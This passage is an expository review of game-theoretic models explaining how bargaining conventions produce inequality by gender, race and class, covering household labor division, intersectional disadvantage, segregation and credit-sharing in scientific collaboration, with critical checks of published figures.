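Bowles and Naidu's historical example also fits poorly with the number of people their model requires to deviate. Under apartheid in South Africa, white employers offered Black workers menial jobs at low wages, and the real wages of Black gold miners did not rise between 1910 and 1970. After waves of strikes in the 1970s and 1980s, many employers raised wages and promoted Black workers, years before the first democratic election in 1994. Yet strikers never made up more than 11 percent of the non-agricultural labor force, while the model requires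 more than half of the disadvantaged class to deviate. Employers may have given in early because they expected the unrest to grow, but employers in the model respond only to what has already happened.

### Unequal pay among equals

Kamp and Fish (2024), in *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality*, asked whether pay could differ in a hiring market where nobody starts with an advantage. All candidates are equally productive, and a coin toss decides whether the firm or the candidate makes the first offer. If one side rejects an offer, either can leave and look for another match, or they can continue bargaining after a delay. Each side's outside option depends on what it can expect from its next match.

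Kamp and Fish proved that many divisions can then be equilibria, including some that pay two types of candidate very differently. Suppose the types are equally common, each round of delay shrinks the surplus by 10 percent, and someone who leaves a match keeps 40 percent of the value of an average new one. Under their formulas, the first type can get 71 percent of the surplus and the second 8 percent. Leaving is then worth 28 percent of the surplus to the first type but only 3 percent to the second. The second type has a poor outside option because the next firm would also pay it 8 percent.

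Equal pay is also an equilibrium of the same market, and the theorem doesn't show which outcome a real market would reach. Kamp and Fish studied learning separately, in a simpler game with two players, at most two rounds of offers and no outside option. Their players used a standard algorithm that favors whatever would have done best so far but penalizes moving away from a reference point. In one example, where shares come in sixteenths, a firm that first offers half ends up giving one candidate 1/16 of the surplus and another 15/16. The candidates are equally productive but start with different demands. The algorithm can therefore turn different starting demands into lasting differences in pay, but the example doesn't show that candidates who also start with the same strategy would end up with different pay.

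Unequal power is therefore not necessary for unequal pay. Axtell and colleagues already showed this in tagged populations of people who learn from memory, and the hiring market extends the result to negotiators who think ahead. The hiring market also makes it harder to interpret worse outside options as the cause of lower pay. If a group has both, either may have caused the other. Telling which would require evidence from before the convention formed, or a change in outside options unrelated to pay.

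## Gender and the household division of labor

Most of the bargaining models so far start with a resource that is ready to divide. A household has to produce what it shares, and many of its tasks take years to learn, so two partners usually do better if they master different ones. In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), Cailin O'Connor argues that gender serves as a convention for who learns which tasks. Boys learn one set and girls another, so that any man and woman who form a household have complementary skills.

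### Two partners, two tasks

Suppose a household needs one partner to plough and the other to cook. If they divide the tasks, the one who ploughs gets a payoff of 3 and the one who cooks gets 2. If both plough or both cook, each gets nothing. O'Connor calls this a complementary coordination problem, because the partners have to do different things.

Without a label, young people have to pick a skill without knowing what their future partner will pick. If $p$ is the share who learn to plough, ploughers average $3(1-p)$ and cooks average $2p$. The two are equal when $p$ is 3/5. Everyone then averages 1.2, because 52 percent of households end up with two ploughers or two cooks.

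If every household has one man and one woman, a gendered rule prevents all these failures:

| Rule | Men average | Women average |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Men plough, women cook | 3 | 2 |
| Women plough, men cook | 2 | 3 |
| Each household tosses a coin | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Under the rule that men plough, women get less than men but 0.8 more than they would with no rule. In the hawk–dove game, by contrast, the losing side was worse off with a permanent label than before.

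The rule is also hard to abandon, because a woman who learns to plough while everyone else follows the rule is paired with a man who also ploughs, and gets a payoff of 0 instead of 2. Women do better by ploughing only if more than 40 percent of men cook, and men do better by cooking only if more than 60 percent of women plough.

Assigning roles by coin toss is as efficient as assigning them by gender and treats both sexes alike, but it comes too late if the partners have spent their childhoods learning a skill. Taking turns has a similar drawback. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Origins of Unfairness* explains that when specialization is beneficial, the same side keeps the worse role and the inequality accumulates. In Behavioral Scientist's *Gendered Division of Labor Served a Purpose*, O'Connor gives the example of turning wool into a sweater, a skill that is impractical for everyone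 in a household to master. People know a child's gender long before they know whom the child will live with, so they can use it to guide training from the start.

The rule's efficiency does not make it fair to give men the better role, because the reverse rule is equally efficient. Folbre (2019) defines exploitation as an unfair division of the gains from coordination, so an arrangement can benefit both sides and still be exploitative. In the example, coordination adds 2.6 to a household's total, and women get less than a third of that.

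### From dividing work to dividing goods

Two identical people have no basis for deciding who ploughs. Gender breaks this symmetry by giving them one. In the model in *Evolving a Gendered Division of Labor* (O'Connor 2025), men copy successful men and women copy successful women. As with the green and yellow tags, small chance differences between the groups grow, and the population always ends up with the two genders in complementary roles.

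This explains why men and women do different work, but a household could still split the harvest equally, whoever grew it. O'Connor argues that some roles give people control over food or other necessities, so they lose less if the household breaks up. This better outside option tends to bring them a larger share. In the lecture, O'Connor cites a 2013 study by Alesina and colleagues, who found that men have more economic power in societies that traditionally farmed with ploughs than in those that used hoes. Usually only men are strong enough to plough. Violence against women can also make the outside options unequal.

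However, unequal rewards can emerge without any difference in power. In *Inequality and inequity in the emergence of conventions*, Cochran and O'Connor (2019) studied a game in which two players first divide the work and then divide what it produces. Each player shirks, works or toils, and keeps free time worth 6, 5 or 4 respectively. The project fails if both shirk, or if one shirks and the other merely works. Otherwise it yields 10, and each player asks for 4, 5 or 6. If their requests total more than 10, they keep only the value of their free time.

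Cochran and O'Connor distinguish inequality, where one group gets more, from inequity, where equal contributions don't bring equal rewards. If one side toils and gets 6 while the other shirks and gets 4, the shares are unequal but equitable. They ran three versions of the model with two identical groups. In the first two, people imitated successful members of their own group. In the third, ten agents made best replies to remembered encounters. The equitable conventions are in bold:

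| Convention between the groups | Total payoffs | Imitation, fixed demands | Imitation, demands depend on partner's effort | Best replies from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both work, both get 5** | 10, 10 | 20% | 31% | 34% |
| **One shirks and gets 4, the other toils and gets 6** | 10, 10 | 11% | 3% | 17% |
| Both work, one gets 4, the other 6 | 9, 11 | 17% | 4% | 23% |
| One shirks, the other toils, both get 5 | 11, 9 | 33% | 46% | 22% |
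| One shirks and gets 6, the other toils and gets 4 | 12, 8 | 19% | 6% | 4% |

Inequitable conventions emerged in about 69 percent of runs in the first version and 56 percent in the second. In another 9 percent of runs in the second version, some members of one group worked harder than others, and the other group left more for the harder workers. People could therefore reward effort, but they often settled on a convention of not doing so.

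The 69 percent rate of inequity is close to what chance would produce. The game has nine possible conventions if those favoring different groups are counted separately, and six of them are inequitable, so picking one at random would produce inequity 67 percent of the time. The result shows that learning between groups has little special tendency to reach equity, not that it favors inequity. A single population without categories is a more informative comparison. There, everyone ended up working equally for equal rewards in 60 percent of runs, and in the other runs everyone at least had the same expected payoff.

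The result held up when Cochran and O'Connor changed the payoffs in the imitation model with fixed demands. Equitable conventions never emerged from more than 44 percent of starting points, even when the joint product was worth 400. In the memory model, larger populations were more likely to share both work and rewards equally, so the results for ten agents may overstate how often a large society would end up with inequity.

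### Tasks that change hands between societies

Men and women differ physically on average, and such differences can make one assignment of tasks better than the other. Suppose each partner gets 3 if the man takes a certain task and 2 if the woman does. Under the two-group replicator equations, the better assignment emerges from nearly two-thirds of starting points. The worse one emerges from the rest, and once it is in place, nobody gains by being the only one to abandon it.

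O'Connor (2020), in *Measuring Conventionality*, proposes measuring how arbitrary an outcome is by its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i,$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that assignment $i$ emerges. With two possible assignments, $H$ is 1 if they are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. In O'Connor's simulations, $H$ fell from 1 to 0.24 as the better assignment's advantage grew. At 0.24, the worse assignment still emerges about 4 percent of the time.

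O'Connor applied the same measure to data that Murdock and Provost published in 1973 on 50 activities, such as house building and rope making, in 185 societies. Hunting large aquatic animals has an $H$ of 0, because only men do it. Spinning has an $H$ of 0.52, which corresponds to women doing it in about 88 percent of the societies counted. Making leather goods has an $H$ of 0.99, because it is men's work about as often as women's. Many societies treat rope making, carrying burdens and caring for small animals as the work of one gender, but they differ on which.

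Tasks like rope making, which some societies assign to men and others to women, are the best evidence for O'Connor's account. If physical differences decided who did these tasks, the same sex should do them nearly everywhere, and if gender didn't matter, both men and women should do them in each society. The exact values of $H$ deserve less weight. O'Connor left out tasks that both men and women perform in many societies, and combined tasks that one gender does exclusively with those it does predominantly. Societies also copy their neighbors, so the 185 cases are not independent. The division of tasks is also less strict than these values suggest. In Sapiens' *How Allocating Work Aided Our Evolutionary Success*, an anthropologist describes the gendered patterns among hunter-gatherers as averages that individuals can deviate from.

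O'Connor writes in the Behavioral Scientist essay that men and women in the United States seem to do about the same total amount of work on average, but that working mothers do a disproportionate share. Women often do more at home than their husbands even when they work as much outside it.

### Gender as a focal point

People who can't communicate often coordinate on whatever stands out, which Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Holm (2000), in *Gender Based Focal Points*, tested whether gender can serve as one. According to Holm's companion paper *Sex Discrimination or Paranoia?*, 145 Swedish and 164 American students each had to divide $100, or 500 kronor in Sweden, with an anonymous student whose sex they knew. Each could ask for 60 or 40 percent, and both got nothing unless their claims added up to exactly 100 percent. This is the ploughing and cooking game with the payoffs multiplied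 by 20.

| | Sweden: asked for 60 | Sweden: average earnings | US: asked for 60 | US: average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women facing women | 66.7% | $22.30 | 47.5% | $24.90 |
| Women facing men | 35.3% | $24.40 | 20.6% | $22.50 |
| Men facing men | 51.9% | $25.00 | 50.0% | $25.00 |
| Men facing women | 68.3% | $31.00 | 52.3% | $28.80 |

Holm calculated earnings from how often players chose each option, converting the Swedish earnings to a $100 prize. In the equilibrium without labels, everyone would average $24. Swedish women who faced men earned about that much, while the men they faced earned $7 more. Gender improved coordination, but nearly all the benefit went to men. If everyone had followed the convention, men would have earned $60 and women $40.

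In the American sample, women gave way to men, but men hardly took advantage of it. Four in five women asked for 40, so a man who asked for 60 would have averaged about $48, yet nearly half the men asked for 40. In the two countries combined, the other player's sex significantly affected women's choices (p = 0.0007) but not men's (p = 0.22).

Later experiments make the finding look fragile. *Gender Effects in the Battle of the Sexes* (Adriani, Pompeo and Sonderegger, 2021) reports that Boschini and colleagues found no such effect in a large sample of the Swedish population. In the paper's own online experiment with 1,676 people, Indian participants were more likely to insist on the larger payoff when they faced a woman. The effect was strongest among women with less education and absent among people with university degrees. In Norway, only highly educated men responded to the other player's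 gender, and they were more insistent with men.

Adriani and colleagues also asked participants what they expected the other player to do, and found that these expectations did not explain the differences. This counts against the convention account, in which a woman gives way because she expects a man to insist. The researchers suggest that less educated Indian women may instead find it more acceptable for a man than for a woman to come out ahead of them. However, the measure of expectations was coarse, because each participant simply guessed which of two actions the other player would choose.

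Görges (2021), in *Of housewives and feminists*, had real couples play a similar game. Women chose "Career" significantly less often when the options were called "Career" and "Family" instead of A and B, so they responded to what the tasks meant even though they knew their partner well. Like Holm's students, they brought their ideas about gender to the experiment. These experiments can therefore show how people use an existing convention, but not how one emerges.

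### Does the model presuppose gender?

O'Connor claims that people use gender to divide labor and also that "gender itself exists in order to divide labor". Critics, including the philosopher Daniel Saunders, ask whether O'Connor's model presupposes the gender categories whose origin it should explain. People in the model copy members of their own gender, so they must already distinguish the genders and care about the difference.

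In a review of the book, Watkins and Smead (2020) tested this claim with a model in which everyone can copy everyone else. Each strategy specifies what to do as a man and as a woman, and a woman can copy a man's whole strategy. Rules that assigned tasks by gender still spread, so the division of labor does not depend on people copying their own gender.

Populations divided tasks by gender less often when they could use other traits. Watkins and Smead added an imaginary eye color, with red, green and blue equally common. Populations came to divide tasks by eye color in 61 percent of 1,000 runs and by gender in 39 percent. Two people who meet at random have different eye colors two-thirds of the time but different genders only half the time, so more pairs can coordinate by eye color. When people could also divide tasks by height, with the taller person taking one task and the shorter the other,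 the share of runs in which populations divided tasks by gender fell to 30 percent.

These simulations leave out one of gender's main advantages because they pair people at random. O'Connor points out that households often contain one man and one woman. All such couples can use gender to decide who does what, while a third of them would still share an eye color, so they couldn't use it this way. But this reply assumes that people already pair up by sex, so it supports Watkins and Smead's view that gender became important because sex already was. O'Connor also attributes gender's role partly to the importance of sex in reproduction, and acknowledges that the models don't fully explain where types come from. The objection doesn't undermine the more modest claim that the need to divide labor can turn an existing difference into a set of social roles.

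*Binary or nonbinary?* (2024) models gender identities themselves as evolving. A two-gender world and a nonbinary world are both stable in the model, but a learning algorithm moves the population toward the nonbinary one because flexible identities make it easier to find a match. The gender categories that emerge in a model can therefore depend on how people find partners.

### Comparative advantage and household bargaining

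Economists can explain a gendered division of labor by comparative advantage, without appealing to convention. Suppose that in a day a man produces 4 units by ploughing and a woman 3, while either produces 2 by cooking. The household gets 6 units if he ploughs and she cooks, but 5 if they swap. He has a comparative advantage in ploughing, and each couple could discover this without knowing what other couples do. This explains men's near-monopoly on big game hunting better than it explains rope making, which is men's work in some societies and women's in others, unless local conditions determine who has the advantage.

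Other economic models involve a marriage market, in which young people choose skills that will combine well with those of a future spouse. In these models, too, the typical equilibria divide labor completely by gender, and either gender can end up in either role. In the 2025 lecture, O'Connor objects that every generation of young people would have to make complicated forecasts anew. Copying successful adults of one's own gender is simpler, and also explains why the pattern persists. But since both kinds of model lead to the same divisions of labor, observing who does what can't show which is right.

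Household bargaining models focus on what each partner could expect if the relationship ended. Deb (2025), in *The Psychology of Inequality*, argues that these outside options help explain why women in many societies do a disproportionate share of unpaid housework and still consider the arrangement fair. Bargaining can explain why one partner has more free time, but it less easily explains why the same chores fall to women across households.

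Changes in technology could help distinguish these explanations. If a machine removes the need for strength, comparative advantage predicts that women will take up the task wherever that benefits the household, while a convention could keep men doing it. Researchers could test household bargaining by comparing couples within one society. The bargaining explanation predicts that women with better outside options do less housework, whereas under a strict convention they do about as much as their neighbors. A sudden change in what people look for in a spouse would test the marriage-market models, which predict that young people will soon train for different tasks. If young people mostly copy successful adults, their training should change more slowly.

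Another comparison is with couples who can't or don't want to divide chores by gender. If gender mainly helps people coordinate, these couples should have more trouble settling who does what, or should find another rule. In her essay, O'Connor quotes a woman who had divided chores at random with her husband and found that their negotiations grew more contentious after they had a child. One couple's experience is only an illustration, and a new child brings more work however a couple divides chores. A proper test would compare couples with similar workloads, including same-sex couples.

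## Intersecting identities and who meets whom

The men and women in the household models differ only in gender. Real people also differ in race, age and class, and others may react to one of these traits or to several at once. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" for what happens to people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. Her 1989 essay discusses a case in which Black women challenged a "last hired, first fired" practice at General Motors. The court refused to treat Black women as a class of their own, and it found no sex discrimination because the company had hired and kept white women.

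O'Connor, Bright and Bruner (2018), in *The Emergence of Intersectional Disadvantage*, asked whether bargaining conventions could produce a special disadvantage for people with intersecting identities, even when everyone has identical abilities and preferences.

### Three ways to use two identities

Everyone in the model has a gender and a race. Men outnumber women, white people outnumber Black people by the same margin, and the two traits are independent. The labels only help readers keep track of the groups. People ask for 6 or 4 out of 10 and copy others who do well.

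In the minimal and moderate versions, people bargain in two places. At work they notice only the other person's race, and in the market only the other person's gender. These two versions differ in whom people copy. In the strong version, people bargain in one place and notice the other person's combination of race and gender.

| Version | Whom people copy | White men ask for 6 | Black women ask for 6 |
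|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | same race at work, same gender in the market | 45% | 11% |
| Moderate | same race and gender | 76% | 1.5% |
| Strong | same race and gender | 90% | 9% |

The first two rows give the share of runs in which a group asks for 6 in both places, with the largest majorities tried. The last row gives the average share of bargains with other groups in which a group asks for 6, with majorities of 90 percent, so it can't be compared directly with the other rows.

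The minimal version contains two separate Red King effects, each giving the majority the larger share in at most two-thirds of runs. Two-thirds squared is 44 percent and one-third squared is 11 percent, almost exactly the published figures. O'Connor and colleagues concede that this is arguably not an intersectional effect.

They attribute the much larger gap in the moderate version to a greater difference in learning speed between the largest and smallest groups. This is hard to reconcile with the ceiling of two-thirds. If the two places are independent, a figure of 76 percent implies that each majority wins about 87 percent of the time, which no difference in speed can produce when all starting points are equally likely.

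Some of the extra disadvantage may come from how the simulations begin and have little to do with combined identities. In the strong version, a strategy names a demand for each of the four groups, so there are 16 strategies. Random mixes of these strategies rarely stray far from an even split between demands of 6 and 4. If all mixes are equally likely, then in about 91 percent of them more than a third of a group starts out demanding 6, and a tiny group facing that learns to demand 4. This is very close to the published 90 and 9 percent.

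### More than the sum?

Theorists of intersectionality often call intersectional disadvantage "non-additive" but rarely say what additive disadvantage would be. O'Connor and colleagues propose two benchmarks for additivity. They illustrate both with an employer who discriminates against Black applicants with one probability and against women with another.

Under the coin-toss benchmark, the employer considers either race or gender, whichever happens to come to mind. A Black woman's risk of rejection then lies between the risk from race alone and the risk from gender alone. Under the two-hurdle benchmark, the employer considers both and rejects her if either counts against her. If each independently has a 20 percent chance of counting against her, her risk is 36 percent.

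Black women did worse than the coin-toss benchmark in every version, except when the groups had equal sizes and equal outside options. This result is easy to produce, since it appears even in the minimal version, where the two effects are unrelated. Black women did worse than the two-hurdle benchmark only at some settings, such as majorities of 90 percent in the moderate version.

In another example, Black people were a minority at work and men had a better outside option at home. The risk was 30 percent for women, 55 percent for Black people and 75 percent for Black women. The risk for Black women was higher than the two-hurdle benchmark of 69 percent but lower than the 85 percent sum of the two separate risks.

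In a version based on power alone, all four groups are the same size, and people notice the full combination of race and gender. White men have an outside option of 3, Black women have an outside option of 0, and white women and Black men share a middle value. When that middle value is also 0, the three weaker groups do equally badly. As it rises to 2.5, white women and Black men do better, but Black women do worse and end up asking for 6 only about 1 percent of the time. Someone who tracked only the averages for women and for Black people could miss this decline.

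### Twenty-four to one

When meetings are random, the imbalance in contact rates behind the Red King effect is larger for people who belong to two minorities than for those who belong to one. If two minorities each make up 20 percent of a population and the traits are independent, 4 percent of people belong to both. These people meet outsiders 96 percent of the time, and outsiders meet them 4 percent of the time. The ratio is 24 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for a single minority.

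A sixfold increase in the ratio has a fairly modest effect in the two-demand equations. With demands of 6 and 4, it raises the majority's chance of getting the larger share from about 57 to about 63 percent.

The figure of 24 to 1 also depends on how people categorize each other. It holds only if a Black woman treats all outsiders alike and they treat her combination of race and gender as a category. If buyers and sellers notice only gender, she learns about men as fast as a white woman does, and the ratio is 4 to 1. If they notice every combination, she has three kinds of outsider to learn about. The ratio is then 16 to 1 with the 64 percent who belong to neither minority, and 4 to 1 with each of the two groups that belong to only one.

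Whether the two identities are independent matters just as much. *Intersectional inequalities in social networks* (Martin-Gutierrez, Cartier van Dissel and Karimi, 2024) gives the limits on how far two minorities can overlap. If each minority is 20 percent of the population, the overlap can be anything from zero to 20 percent. People outside the overlap outnumber those in it by 99 to 1 when the overlap is 1 percent, and by 9 to 1 when it is 10 percent. If the same people belong to both minorities, the ratio is 4 to 1, the same as for either minority alone.

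Segregation leaves the ratio unchanged, as it does for a single minority. Belonging to two minorities should be an advantage if the low demand is worth little enough for the Red Queen effect to appear.

### Bargaining with the neighbors

Most people don't meet others at random, so Poza and colleagues moved the class model of Axtell and colleagues onto a ten-by-ten grid whose edges wrap around. They scattered 50 agents of each tag over the grid and let each agent bargain only with its eight neighbors. Agents remembered ten demands from each tag, replied to the most common one, and made a random demand 1 percent of the time. Poza and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, for up to 30,000 periods each.

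In 81 percent of runs, the whole population settled into one of the original model's regimes, including the discriminatory ones. In about another 8 percent, the random layout had cut some agents off from the rest, and the separate clusters settled into their own regimes.

Most of the remaining runs contained connected regions with different habits. Agents with the same tag might share equally with each other in one region and remain fractious in the next. Agents on the border kept these habits from spreading between regions. A border agent might have three same-tag neighbors in its own region and one in the other. Demands from the other region would then fill more than half of its ten memories only about 2 percent of the time, so it would rarely pass on that region's habits.

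Poza and colleagues used an algorithm to divide the agents in these runs into communities, and found that 92 percent of agents either behaved like their community or sat on a border. The figure is high partly because it includes border agents however they behaved, and many agents sat on a border because the communities averaged at most about eight members.

The grid also allows agents with the same tag to follow an unequal convention among themselves, which is impossible in a well-mixed population. In one small layout, agents in one column can ask for 70 while those in the next ask for 30, because their positions distinguish them as a second tag would.

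It is unclear whether the grid makes discrimination between tags more likely. Discriminatory conventions were more frequent than in the original model, but Poza and colleagues attribute this to their simpler decision rule. They also did not measure how long the conventions lasted. A small neighborhood may switch to equal sharing sooner, as Axtell and colleagues expected, but the borders suggest that the switch may stay local.

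### When segregation protects and when it entrenches

Suppose greens get 70 and yellows get 30 when they bargain with each other, and two people of the same color get 50 each. A yellow then averages 40 if half of its bargains are with greens, and 48 if only a tenth are. Segregation therefore raises the average yellows get, even though the 70–30 convention stays the same.

Segregation also makes the convention last longer. In the class model, the memories that sustain the convention change only when members of different groups meet, so cutting these mixed meetings from half of all bargains to a tenth makes it last five times as long on average. Segregation does further harm when the mixed bargains are the valuable ones, as they may be for junior scientists who need senior coauthors.

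Clustering can determine which group is advantaged. In *Imitating the winner leads to discrimination*, Jensen and Bornholdt (2017) studied a cooperation game in which people can give up 1 unit of payoff to give a neighbor a larger benefit $b$. Each person on a 100-by-100 grid has a blue or green label, with blues common at one end and greens at the other. People can help everyone, nobody, only blues or only greens, and they copy successful neighbors of either color.

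When people strongly favor copying their most successful neighbor, regional hierarchies form. In a region that favors people labeled blue, even those labeled green help only blues. A green who copies a prosperous blue picks up the habit of helping blues, although the blue prospered because of the label and gains nothing from the habit.

When the benefit is above about 4, which is the number of neighbors each person has, people favor the local majority. A group that lives together is then safe at home but exploited elsewhere. When the benefit is slightly below 4, people help only the local minority, so living together exposes a group to exploitation. This game differs from bargaining, and people in it can't base their behavior on their own label, but it shows that clustering has no fixed effect, even within one model.

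The effects of segregation along two traits can compound. In the network model of Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, one person forms a tie to another only if the other passes a separate test on each trait. Suppose people accept 80 percent of those who share a trait and 20 percent of those who don't. If each trait has a 20 percent minority and the two traits are independent, someone in one minority attracts 47 percent as many ties as someone in neither. Someone in both minorities attracts 22 percent as many as someone in neither, which is 47 percent of 47 percent.

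When the traits are correlated, at some settings each minority as a whole is better connected than its majority, while people who belong to both minorities are worse connected than everyone else on average. This can happen when most members of each minority are in the majority on the other trait, and these two mixed groups are the largest in the population.

The model, when fitted to friendships in American high schools, explained 92 percent of the variation in popularity gaps between groups, though it overstated the size of the gaps. The fit is good, but the researchers had estimated the students' preferences from the same friendships. Popularity also differs from the share a person gets in a bargain, though it affects how often people get to bargain and with whom.

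Integration may need help to get started. In simulations for *Network Creation with Homophilic Agents* (2022), agents who preferred their own type stayed fairly integrated if they started that way and could not delete ties. The paper suggests a large initial investment in permanent links. For a group disadvantaged by a convention, this would mean more bad bargains at first but a better chance of overturning the convention.

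### Is this what intersectionality means?

Intersectionality has several versions, so the models can't be tested against a single thesis. Gasdaglis and Madva list versions about social kinds, oppression, lived experience, antidiscrimination law and statistical method, and they worry about treating intersectionality as a general hypothesis in any one field.

The models fit best with the claim that a combined disadvantage can exceed what the separate ones would suggest. They fit less well with the stronger claim that systems of power shape each other. *The Architecture of Hierarchy* (2026) describes race, gender, class and citizenship as interlocking structures that cannot be analyzed one at a time, and adds that concentrated wealth helps dominant groups divide those who might unite against them. In the bargaining models, nobody forms or divides a coalition, and the convention about race at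 work never changes the convention about gender in the market. O'Connor and colleagues suggest that it could if bargaining at work determined what people had to bargain over elsewhere, but they did not model this.

O'Connor and colleagues say they kept the models simple deliberately. The philosopher Tommy Curry had accused intersectional theorists of circular explanations that build assumptions about how a group behaves into the definition of the group. The groups in the models have no culture, stereotypes or biases that could produce the result by assumption. If special disadvantage still appears, it can arise under minimal conditions, and removing prejudice would not be enough to prevent it. O'Connor and colleagues see the models as a source of hypotheses to use alongside richer historical and descriptive work.

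This answers the charge of circularity about behavior but not about categories, because people in the moderate and strong versions treat "Black woman" as a distinct type from the outset. Neither version explains why they do so, which is the same question Watkins and Smead raised about gender.

The models also predict a pattern that may be wrong. When the groups differ only in size, people in both minorities are worst off, which matches the theory social psychologists call "double jeopardy". *Race, Sexual Orientation, and Intersectionality in Distributive Negotiation Outcomes for Men* contrasts this theory with "intersectional invisibility", the theory that people with several marginalized identities seem less typical of each group and are easier to overlook. If opponents don't see someone as a typical member of a group, they may not apply that group's convention. The legal scholar Athena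 Mutua has argued that the most obvious extension of the non-additive claim is false for Black men.

O'Connor and colleagues accept that such evidence would count against their claims. They expect at least the coin-toss benchmark to fail wherever groups of unequal size or power divide resources, and they propose testing this with laboratory bargaining games. Small groups are harder to study in experiments than in simulations. If two independent minorities each make up 20 percent of the population, a session would need 25 people to include, on average, one person in both.

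## Sharing credit in scientific collaboration

In most of the bargaining models so far, people can't choose whom they meet. Scientists can usually choose their coauthors, so someone who keeps getting a poor deal from members of one group can work with another group or alone. That protects them from unfair terms but splits the field into separate circles. Rewards for reuniting the circles can bring the unfair terms back.

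### Credit as the pie

Rubin and O'Connor (2018), in *Discrimination and Collaboration in Science*, treat a joint paper as a demand game over credit. The two collaborators have to settle how much work each does and whose name comes first, so a demand is a claim to credit for a given amount of work. A scientist who does most of the work and wants to be first author demands a fair share, 5 out of 10. One who does most of the work and accepts second place demands less, and one who does little and wants first place demands more. If the demands are incompatible, the project fails. Because the game has only two players, it fits fields with large teams poorly.

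Scientists can also work alone instead of collaborating. If a solo paper brings 4.5 units of credit for the same effort, a scientist will join a team that offers 5 and turn down one that offers 4. *Dynamics and Diversity in Epistemic Communities* (O'Connor and Bruner, 2017) models this choice. In the model, members of a disadvantaged minority learned to work alone more often. Here too, smaller minorities were more likely to end up disadvantaged.

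### Dropping bad partners

Rubin and O'Connor first modeled scientists who couldn't change their collaborators. Each scientist made whatever demand would have done best against those collaborators in the previous round. In nearly every population, members of the same group came to share equally. Equal sharing was also the most common outcome between groups, but discriminatory conventions emerged in a substantial fraction of runs. With demands of 6 and 4, small minorities again tended to get the smaller share.

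Faster learning, which causes the Red King effect, plays no part in this. Suppose that ten majority and five minority members have ten mixed projects between them. On average, a minority member then has two collaborators from the other group, and a majority member has one. If everyone starts with a random demand, the chances that each demand is the best reply are:

| Best reply | Minority member with two outside collaborators | Majority member with one |
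|---|---|---|
| Ask for 4 | **5/9** | 1/3 |
| Ask for 5 | 3/9 | 1/3 |
| Ask for 6 | **1/9** | 1/3 |

If either of the two collaborators asks for 6, the minority member does best by asking for 4, because getting 4 from both beats getting 5 or 6 from only one.

Next, Rubin and O'Connor fixed an unfair convention and let scientists choose their partners. In mixed projects, the majority member received 6 and the minority member 4, while in projects within a group, each member received 5. Each scientist could have only a limited number of projects. Both scientists had to agree to start a project, but either could end it.

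At first, scientists accepted any collaborator, since some credit is better than none. Once minority members had no room for more projects, they began to replace majority collaborators with members of their own group. Majority members would have preferred to keep the mixed projects, but fewer and fewer minority members were willing, so they turned to each other. As long as the minority had enough members to fill each other's schedules, at least 95 percent of collaborations ended up within groups.

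When both demands and partners could change, most populations became partly segregated, and some majority members went on demanding 6 from the minority. Rubin and O'Connor measured segregation by

$$I = \frac{h-w}{1-w},$$

where $h$ is the share of a group's collaborations that are internal and $w$ is the group's share of the population. The measure is 0 if people pair up at random and 1 if the groups never mix. In two sample runs with a 30 percent minority, it was 0.49 where demands of 6 were common in the majority and 0.10 where equal demands were.

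In these simulations and similar ones in *Promoting Diverse Collaborations* (Schneider, Rubin and O'Connor 2017), about 40 percent of the majority ended up with a strategy of demanding 6 from the minority when the minority made up 10 percent of the population. When the groups were the same size, about 10 percent did. The 40 percent figure probably overstates how much discrimination people learn, because a third of the majority starts with that strategy by chance, and scientists who have no collaborators in the other group never revise it. If ten minority members have three projects each, they can work with at most 30 of the 90 majority members at a time.

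Segregation can also arise because the advantaged group refuses to collaborate, if its members produce more credit. Suppose two established scientists together produce 15 units of credit, a mixed pair 14 and two newcomers 10. Peers split credit equally, but established scientists take 60 percent in mixed pairs. An established scientist then gets 8.4 units with a newcomer and 7.5 with a peer, while a newcomer gets 5.6 with an established scientist and 5 with a peer. Both prefer the mixed pair, much as professors and graduate students do. If the totals are instead 18, 13 and 10, newcomers still prefer mixed pairs, but established scientists refuse because they get only 7.8 units with a newcomer and 9 with a peer. An observer who sees only that the groups are segregated can't tell which one refused to collaborate.

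### What research might lose

O'Connor and Bruner argue that disadvantaging minorities may also slow the progress of science. One reason is that people from different backgrounds may bring different ideas and assumptions to a problem. But they may not have to work in the same team. If one scientist discovers A, another discovers B, and C follows from the two together, anyone who reads both papers can work out C.

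Rubin and O'Connor reply that A and B may each be too minor to publish separately. They add that working together may change how people think, citing a study in which members of racially diverse juries shared more information. Finally, if scientists exchange ideas mainly with their coauthors, ideas spread more slowly through a segregated network.

These models don't simulate the quality of research, so it is an assumption that having fewer mixed teams makes research worse, and it needs testing. Some evidence for it is that ethnically mixed teams tend to publish in more prestigious journals and get more citations, but Schneider and colleagues note that this may be partly because authors from different circles can tell more people about their work. Successful scientists may also find it easier to attract varied collaborators. A better test would assign scientists to teams at random and have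 judges rate the results without knowing who produced them. Even then, a mixed team might do no better if it ignored some of its members. *Epistemic Inclusion as the Key to Benefiting from Cognitive Diversity in Science* (2023) argues that science benefits from diverse thinking only if researchers are open to minority viewpoints.

### Who gets the credit

*Women are credited less in science than men* (Ross, Glennon and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of credit within teams. It used payroll records from American universities to identify everyone who worked on 9,778 research teams, including people who never became authors. Among members of the same team with the same job title and similar time on the project, women were 13 percent less likely than men to appear as authors on a given article and 58 percent less likely to appear on a patent. These controls removed nearly four-fifths of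 the raw gap for articles and about half of the gap for patents, which means that much of the difference comes from the positions women hold.

Payroll records don't show what each person did, so unmeasured differences in contribution could explain part of the remaining gap. Ross and colleagues also surveyed scientists. Forty-three percent of the women and 38 percent of the men said a team had left them off a paper they had contributed to. Among those who gave a reason, 49 percent of women and 39 percent of men said others had underestimated their contribution. But fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted responded, and people may misjudge their own contributions.

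Some of the women's comments fit a bargaining convention. One had not pushed for authorship, and another said senior authors had shamed her in front of the group for asking. If asking for a fair share usually fails, asking for little is the best reply. But senior researchers often decide who becomes an author, so differences in power alone could produce the same experiences.

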